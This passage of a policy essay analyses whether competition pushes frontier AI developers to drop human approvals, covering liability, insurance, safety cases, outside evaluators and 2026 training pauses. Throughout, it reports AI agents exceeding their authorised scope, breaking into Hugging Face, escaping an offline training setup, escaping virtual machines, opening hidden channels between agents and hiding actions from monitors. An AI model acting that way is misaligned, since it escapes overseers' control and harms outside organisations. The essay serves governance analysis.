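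Whether competition favors developers that work without human approvals depends on how much faster they grow and how often they fail. Suppose two developers start at the same size. One requires approvals and grows by 20% a year, and the other doesn't and grows by 30%. After ten years the second is 2.2 times as large as the first. Now suppose that working without approvals brings a 10% chance each year of an accident that destroys the company. Such companies would then grow by an average of 17% a year (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17), so in a large population the companies that require approvals would grow faster as a group.

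But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and an average is a poor guide to the outcome for so few. If five developers take this gamble independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one is still in business after ten years, and any survivor will be more than twice the size of a careful rival. Liability that works by ruining careless companies after an accident could therefore leave the market to a careless company that happened to avoid one.

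The small number of companies also weakens the analogy with evolution. Biological selection works on large populations over many generations, whereas a few chief executives can see what their rivals are doing, think ahead, and copy caution as well as speed. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models offline. OpenAI had started work on this earlier, so it may not have been copying anyone. Still, if competition selected for the least supervised systems, we would hardly expect two close competitors to accept the same burdensome restriction in the same autumn.

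### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to society. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over more of the work, these institutions need people less, and people lose influence over them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, since each replacement can be a sensible response to competition.

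The argument for human decision points assumes that companies are held accountable, and this mechanism could undermine that accountability. Companies fear liability because courts and legislatures enforce it. If a government came to depend on AI companies for most of its revenue, it might relax the rules that make them pay for harm. Companies would then bear a smaller share of the harm they cause, and human approvals that used to be worth their cost would no longer be.

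Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI can eventually replace people in nearly every important role, and that people will not use their political power to prevent this while they still have it. Neither assumption is absurd, but the argument concerns a longer period than the one in which developers are now deciding what to approve. In American politics in 2026, there was not yet much sign that people would fail to use this power, since senators from both parties wanted AI companies to face more liability.

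### Is poor control bad for business?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that control is not a competitive handicap, because poorly controlled AI is bad business. A company whose system makes expensive mistakes loses customers, and the law can penalise carelessness where the market doesn't do so enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. They argue that people can control a system without approving each action, by using audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes.

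The history of driverless taxis supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. But that accident happened on a public street and had an identifiable victim, and a regulator had the power to suspend the service. A mistake in a developer's internal research may harm no one for months, and no customer sees it. Their argument is therefore stronger for products than for AI systems that build other AI systems.

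The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people adopt AI much faster than institutions do. Doctors and lawyers, for instance, started using chatbots at work without waiting for formal approval. The group also doubts that ordinary controls would hold against systems far more capable than the people and software supervising them. On this view, slow adoption in the wider economy would not protect anyone from fast progress inside a few companies.

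The two sides disagree mainly about whether failures will come early enough, and stay small enough, for companies and courts to learn from them. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it was serious and public but killed nobody, and OpenAI responded with expensive new controls. Yet OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim, and another of its models got around the new controls two months later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Learning from failures has worked so far, but with less margin for error than an ordinary business would want.

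### What developers have given up

Anthropic is the clearest case of competition eroding a commitment. Since 2023 it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this promise when it replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore depended partly on what other companies were doing, not only on Anthropic's own safeguards.

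Nine months later, Anthropic postponed a major training run even though its policy didn't require it to. This is less reassuring than a binding promise, because the company's leaders can end a voluntary delay whenever they want, and the next one may come at a worse time for the company.

Developers have also removed approvals from their products, as Anthropic did when it made a classifier the default in Claude Code. OpenAI sells agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a customer's behalf. Customers who dislike interruptions will prefer products that interrupt them less, so competition in this market works much as Gwern predicted. But judging by Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the approvals removed from Claude Code had not protected people very well.

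People may also hand over much of the supervision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most of the company's security work, including defending against other models. The paper's reason is that safeguards have to improve as fast as the models do. Competition makes this more urgent, but OpenAI would have reason to automate its defences even without rivals, because human guards cannot keep up with machines.

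### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's summer stoppages were partial. After it discovered the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The two-week training halt covered only reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training and evaluations continued. The company restarted its largest run on August 28.

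OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Some of that burden is ongoing, because automated monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have about five-sixths of them left for the work itself. A company that cared only about speed would not accept this unless it expected unmonitored agents to slow it down more.

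OpenAI now wants people to decide whether to stop a model's work after a serious alert, but nobody has to approve the work beforehand. Its monitoring software inspects the models' activity continuously and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's finding a problem. If the problem looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the software pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Close to an hour could still pass after detection before anyone stopped the work, which is longer than Knight Capital's runaway trading lasted.

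A second pause followed in the autumn. OpenAI had by then removed live internet access from its frontier models during training and built an "offline world" of stored web pages to replace it. On September 20, a model found a way out by exploiting a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training and set teams of its own agents to look for further weaknesses. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. They did find unknown software flaws, ways to escape the virtual machines that confined them, and a hidden way to communicate with one another.

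OpenAI ended its pause and resumed frontier training on October 1, eleven days after the escape, and said so publicly on October 23. Its frontier models now train without live internet access, and agents may communicate only where they have authorisation. OpenAI now uses the results of attacks by its own agents as part of the evidence for deciding whether training can proceed. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the internet restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. It told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

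Before this, some people who knew OpenAI had doubted that going offline was practical. One of its security engineers, writing anonymously on X in September, explained that training needs access to many resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. According to InfoCom, he also questioned whether the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. Stored web pages turned out to be a cheaper solution than moving the researchers. Competition may well have encouraged OpenAI to find it, since a company that accepts a restriction still wants to lose as little time as possible.

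OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named it as an example of a model held back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". Commercial caution could explain this decision equally well. Few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a self-interested company to show this kind of restraint.

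The same post describes decision points at a few large steps in development, which the competitive argument does not predict. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers. It added its new requirements while racing other developers, and it admits that they slow its releases. Between these reviews, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring.

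### Anthropic's postponement

Unlike OpenAI's delay, Anthropic's did not follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. In this stage, the model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company had decided to require higher standards of alignment and security than it could meet at the time, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

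Anthropic reassigned staff as well as changing its schedule. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on model capabilities have joined teams working on safety, monitoring and related safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic has also dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. These steps are stronger signals than an essay because they take engineers' time away from improving the next model.

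But the delay loses less than six weeks of progress. Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Researchers can use the interval to find better training methods, so a run that starts in January may partly catch up with one that would have started in November.

Pauses like these also delay work less than a permanent approval requirement would. OpenAI's frontier training stopped for at most eleven days in September. A rule that added one day of waiting to every two weeks of work would add 26 days of delay every year. A company's willingness to stop briefly after a scare, or to wait once before an unusually large run, is only weak evidence that it would tolerate frequent approvals indefinitely.

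### What prompted the pauses?

In its August post, OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. The post discusses safety and security throughout but never mentions liability. This is weak evidence that liability played no role, because a company expecting lawsuits has good reason not to write that it changed its behaviour for fear of them. OpenAI shut down its training service more than two months before LASST sued it, but the risk of a lawsuit could still have influenced that decision, because lawyers can foresee a claim long before anyone files it.

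OpenAI's own rules could also have required some of the restraint. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* states that if a model under development reaches the Critical level of capability, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had therefore committed to this kind of precaution more than a year before it had to decide about Astra. Publishing a rule makes it easier for others to check whether managers followed it, and more embarrassing for managers to ignore it.

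The law may have strengthened that rule, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, how its practices matched the new Californian and European requirements, and said that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. It is unclear whether the precautions for Astra were among those extra practices. This bears on the question of motive, because a company risks penalties for breaking a legal commitment but not a voluntary one.

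Reputation is at least as plausible an explanation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) placed the August changes in the context of growing scrutiny of all the leading laboratories. Outsiders other than Hugging Face were also affected, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even if few of them sue, each is a potential customer, witness for regulators or source of bad publicity.

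Developers also face pressure from their own staff to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards self-improving superintelligence. Employees also argued for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A developer depends heavily on a few skilled researchers and may slow down to keep them, even if no court or regulator would require it.

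Liability explains Anthropic's postponement less well than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic said there had been no incident and an untrained model cannot have injured anyone. Anthropic also had investors to consider, having listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 in the largest public offering in history. It announced the delay eleven days later. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker also began recommending them that day and they joined a widely followed index, so we can infer little from the rise about what investors thought of the delay.

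Critics have suggested less flattering motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would hurt its competitors. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* also reports the view of Semafor's Reed Albergotti that slowing down suits the laboratories financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors can more easily see a path to profit if spending slows. If he is right, budget responsibility would be part of the reason for slowing down. However, a six-week delay saves a company little if it has already paid for its chips, unless it uses them to serve customers in the meantime.

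None of the public evidence separates these motives. Minutes of the meetings where the companies made their decisions might, as might a case in which the motives would have led to different decisions. For example, liability and reputation would be poor explanations if a developer held back a profitable model over a danger that no outsider could have traced to it. A developer that restarted as soon as its lawyers were satisfied, even though its safety staff were not, would be hard to explain by concern for safety. The removal of internet access does not separate the motives, because it protects both other people's computers and the company's legal position.

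### Slowing down together

Amodei doubts that voluntary restraint by individual companies is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Elon Musk expressed support. In the November sequel, Amodei argued that only legislation could make every company comply.

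OpenAI's position is similar but vaguer. It said that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it called for common standards so that companies that take longer over testing do not lose out to faster rivals (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim of a disadvantage. No outsider has measured this disadvantage, and OpenAI benefits from emphasising it when asking for rules that would bind its rivals.

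ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If companies already delay dangerous models on their own, an agreement may be unnecessary. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support his view, since neither waited for the other to go first.

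Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to keep a slow human review. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that company earns 12 and the other earns 3. If both drop it, each earns 7. Each company earns more by dropping the review whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn 7, although both would earn 10 if they kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to cooperate does not solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise.

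Now suppose that a company without the review expects accidents to cost it 3, through damages, lost customers or a suspended licence. If its rival keeps the review, the company earns 10 by keeping it too and 9 by dropping it. If its rival drops the review, the company earns 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. Each company does better to keep the review only if its rival does, so trustworthy information about what the rival is doing could be enough for both to keep it. If accidents cost 5, each company does better to keep the review whatever its rival does, and the companies don't need to coordinate.

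Amodei's call for legislation makes most sense in the first case, OpenAI's common standards in the second and Zuckerberg's position in the third. The short pauses of 2026 look like the third case, since companies made them without any assurance from their rivals. Anthropic's February policy, which made a pause depend partly on its lead over competitors, looks more like one of the other two. The answer may depend on the decision. An accident during a huge run can cost a developer so much that it will check the plan whatever its rivals do. But a developer may keep requiring approval for each of a thousand small experiments only if every competitor has to do the same.

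Even companies that want to coordinate face practical obstacles. They need a way to compare their models, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Competitors that agree to slow down could also break the laws against cartels, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Some suppliers would also lose from a slowdown. Amodei and Altman say the industry needs to slow down, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train most AI systems, disagrees.

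## Which rules could keep human decisions where they matter?

Humans are most likely to keep making the decisions at a few large steps if a rule names those steps and lets someone outside the company check how it decides. Higher liability would also make developers more careful, but they could still drop the human decision whenever isolation, monitoring or insurance cost less. In early December 2026, the strongest measures of both kinds were still proposals, and the leading American developers had accepted mostly voluntary ones.

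### One proposed training run

The rules are easier to compare on a single example. Suppose an automated research system has found a better training method in small experiments and proposes using it at full scale. The run would cost $200 million and take 60 days, and the resulting model would probably be better at AI research than the system that proposed it.

The developer already has a financial reason to have someone review this plan. If we assume, as for the $50 million run discussed earlier, a 2% chance of a ruinous flaw and a reviewer who catches 40% of such flaws, the review is worth $1.6 million. Each day of waiting costs about $330,000 if the chips have other useful work, so the developer would accept a review lasting nearly five days. But to protect the developer's money, the reviewer only needs to check whether the run will work, not what the new model might do to other people.

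Suppose the run also carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 million of damage to other companies, and the catastrophic risk from the earlier judgment-proof example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 trillion of damage, which the developer could not pay. If the reviewer would also catch 40% of these dangers, her review is worth about $4 million more to the rest of the world. A legislature can try to make the developer take that $4 million into account, or it can require the review regardless of how much the developer values it.

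### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to count it. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability. In the example, strict liability would add little because the developer could not pay for most of the catastrophe. The review would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $120,000, which justifies waiting less than nine hours.

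Weil's main proposal addresses this gap. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could compensate the victims. He would therefore have courts charge a developer for that risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for. The charge would be punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss.

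In the example, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 million. The smaller accident happens in one run in a hundred, so a court would have to add about $1 billion to the damages for each one to recover that cost. A review that prevents 40% of the smaller accidents would then save the developer $4 million per run on average, enough to justify 12 more days of waiting. The developer would still choose its own precautions, and a jury would judge the result years later.

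Extra damages for small accidents work only if whatever prevents the small accident also prevents the catastrophe. A developer could buy a filter that stops the small accidents but does nothing about the large one, and it would avoid just as much in damages. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he warns that liability could push companies to eliminate the warning signs of a catastrophe without making it much less likely. He proposes basing the damages on an elasticity, here the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when the smaller harm falls by 1%. If fixing the small problem would not reduce the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is zero and the developer owes nothing extra. The principle is right, but a court would have to estimate the elasticity for a catastrophe that has never occurred, and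 each side would hire experts to dispute the estimate.

American law is also an obstacle. Weil notes that victims must usually prove negligence and that courts can seldom award punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A $1 billion punitive award for a $20 million accident would far exceed that ratio, at 50 times the compensation.

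Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should have a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. His approach has an advantage for the thousands of small decisions that no regulator could list, but it is much weaker for a rare and enormous loss, where it depends on a number that nobody knows.

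### What insurers ask for

The law could require a developer to insure against harm it might cause but could not pay for. Weil's framework, in the outline that Harvard College (2026) published for a February talk, includes compulsory liability insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer covering the example run would expect to pay out about $10.2 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. A review that catches 40% of the dangers would save the insurer about $4 million, so the insurer would have reason to demand one or charge more without it. If no insurer would cover the run at any price, it could not go ahead, so compulsory insurance would give an outside company something close to a veto. States such as California and New York, which do not allow insurance against punitive damages, would have to change that rule first.

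Many insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their cover. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay less than a third of the punitive damages in the example.

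Other companies have begun selling insurance designed for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a customer's system first, and the policy pays for losses if the system later performs much worse than it did in the test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up from the same year, audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. The standard concentrates on testing, security and limits on what an agent can do, and human review of high-risk outputs is only one of its several dozen controls.

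So far, insurers of AI seem to care more about evidence that a system works than about a person's signature on each decision. But insurers do require human checks elsewhere. For example, many policies against payment fraud cover a loss only if an employee first phoned the supposed payee on a known number. The call takes little effort, the payment is large and hard to reverse, and the insurer can easily check afterwards whether anyone made the call. A review before a $200 million training run has the same features, so an insurer could reasonably require one.

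Somebody would first have to price the risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who led an international statement on AI safety research known as the Singapore Consensus, describe methods for pricing the failures of AI agents as "still nascent". American nuclear plants show what a mature insurance system might look like. Each site must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. But the government still decides whether to license each reactor, rather than leaving that decision to insurers.

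### A minimum amount of human work

The most direct alternative is a law that requires people to take part. Chan and colleagues list "whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement" among the questions policymakers may face, but do not recommend a mandate. It is difficult to decide what should count as involvement. If the law required people to do 5% of the original research work, Amdahl's law would limit the total speed-up to 20 times. That limit would be meaningful, but it would apply to harmless and dangerous experiments alike. Companies could also meet the requirement by paying people to do work that does not matter.

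A requirement that a named person approve every run above a certain size would burden developers much less. In the example, the head of research would have to decide on the $200 million run, but the small experiments that led to it would need no approval. Related runs would have to count as one under the law, so that developers could not avoid the requirement by splitting a large run. A regulator could use the permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose, by forbidding companies to list certain actions as needing no human approval.

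A rule that requires human approval guarantees little beyond a signature. Chan and colleagues distinguish a company's capacity to oversee its research from the oversight it actually carries out, and note that cost or negligence can keep actual oversight well below that capacity. To prevent approval without real review, the law would also need to specify what information the approver must have.

### Safety cases

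A safety case supplies that material. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator can reject it.

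OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, applies the idea to research. It proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November 18, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases.

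OpenAI has also built the requirement into its software. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that gives every research job its own identifier. Before a model produces any output, the software running it requests authorization from Control Room. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Once someone decides to stop a job, it halts within 35 seconds. A second model monitors each frontier model in training and can trigger the stop itself. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until the system is working again. OpenAI planned to extend this rule to its other research within days. This design avoids Knight Capital's mistake of setting a limit that its software did not enforce.

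In the example, the research team would write the safety case, perhaps with considerable help from the system that proposed the run. Somebody at the company would approve it, and the software would not start the agents without that approval. This is a human decision point backed by a standing limit. However, OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a law that copied its wording would not apply to a pre-training run such as Anthropic's postponed one.

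How much a review slows development depends mostly on how long it takes to gather evidence. OpenAI used the August hold on its largest planned run to check its safeguards and collect more evidence of the model's alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The run restarted ten days after the company announced the hold. A ten-day delay would cost $3.3 million in the example, which is about twice what the review is worth to the developer in protecting its own money, but less than it is worth to everyone together.

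Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the document as a formality. An AI developer that has already bought the chips and told investors about its next model will be tempted to assume that the model is safe too.

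A reviewer who does not depend on the project could resist that temptation. OpenAI writes only that its internal advisory group and board committee "may" look at such decisions. OpenAI does not need a regulator to accept its safety case, so for now it both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

### Outsiders in the building

Embedded evaluators are meant to make that harder to abuse. They work inside a developer for months, with access to material the public never sees. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have begun work there. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.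 Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are narrower than the "employee-level" access that Altman had promised. Under Apollo's terms, as described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can see the company's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to staff, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new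 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

These evaluators can report on a run but cannot block it, so the run in the example could start before they finished their report. They could still read the safety case, question the researchers who wrote it, and later tell the public that the company had ignored a serious danger. That possibility gives whoever approves the run more reason to read the case properly.

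OpenAI ties its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Amodei welcomed it but warned that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

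Illinois's audit law, SB 315, goes beyond a promise. An auditor can establish whether a developer followed its own procedure, which is useful against a company that writes good rules and ignores them. But an audit doesn't test whether a decision was wise, and it usually comes after the decision. If the developer's procedure let the automated system approve its own training run, an audit might find nothing wrong.

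Outside checks matter because a company's own account of its discipline may be wrong. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he called 80 incidents of "loss of control", and alleged that the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It could give evaluators and auditors a common standard, but it would be founded by the companies they assess.

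### Approvals that an AI system can earn its way out of

These rules are of little use if they put people at the wrong steps. The Singapore Consensus has the clearest principle for choosing those steps. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some from frontier developers, worked on it after a meeting in May 2026. Because nobody can approve every action an agent takes in a long chain, the tenth principle in its companion report on AI agents calls for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help.

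Singapore's government framework, cited by Bengio and colleagues, lists four reasons to stop for approval: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the user has set a boundary. The example run's stakes are high enough to require approval on their own. The run is also partly irreversible, since two months of computing can't be recovered. The small experiments before it would normally meet neither condition.

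The principle also lets companies relax approvals as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This works well for small, frequent jobs. A developer whose agents complete 10,000 similar experiments without a serious failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Large training runs are too infrequent to provide enough evidence in time to justify dropping their approvals. A developer that completed four a year for ten years without a failure still could not rule out a 7% failure rate at the same confidence level.

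Self-improving agents raise a further problem, because one model's good record may not predict how the next will behave. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are "a moving target" and need different methods. They wrote this principle for agents that companies deploy, not for research inside AI laboratories, and it is not binding. A legislature that adapted it to AI development would do well to restart the record with each new frontier model and to exclude the largest runs from any relaxation.

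### A power to say no

Amodei's proposed legislation would move some decisions out of the company. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and somebody outside the developer could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed a set limit without matching safeguards. In the example, the head of research could approve the $200 million run and still be overruled. Apart from compulsory insurance, this is the only measure here that would let someone who does not profit from the run make a decision about it.

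Amodei's waiting period would slow the loop in which AI models help develop new ones. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before doing this research, which would limit the process to between four and six generations of models a year even if every other step took no time. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod" in a reactor. Because the wait does not depend on anyone's judgment, it cannot become a rubber stamp, but it also does not ensure that anyone studies the model during that time.

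The proposal would also keep existing liability for companies that follow the new rules. Otherwise, a developer could defend itself by pointing to its safety case and would have little reason to look for dangers that the regulator had not listed. Legislators can require human decisions at the few steps they foresee and rely on liability for the rest.

Developers could respond to strict rules by moving their work abroad. Liability is harder to escape this way, since victims can generally sue where the harm occurs, and a company with customers there has assets for them to seize. A rule about training runs covers only runs within a government's power, unless it also bars companies from selling models they trained elsewhere without approval. Trump raises a related objection, that strict regulation would help China catch up. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment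 to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies can go more slowly without China catching up. That depends on how well the controls work and how much of their lead the companies would give up.

Critics attack the plan from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts consider it too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI, leaving no such decision for a company to make. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September, in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards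 are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, but it did not specify who would enforce this, as InfoCom reports.

Congress has enacted none of it. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses in January. Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would require a two-thirds majority in each house.
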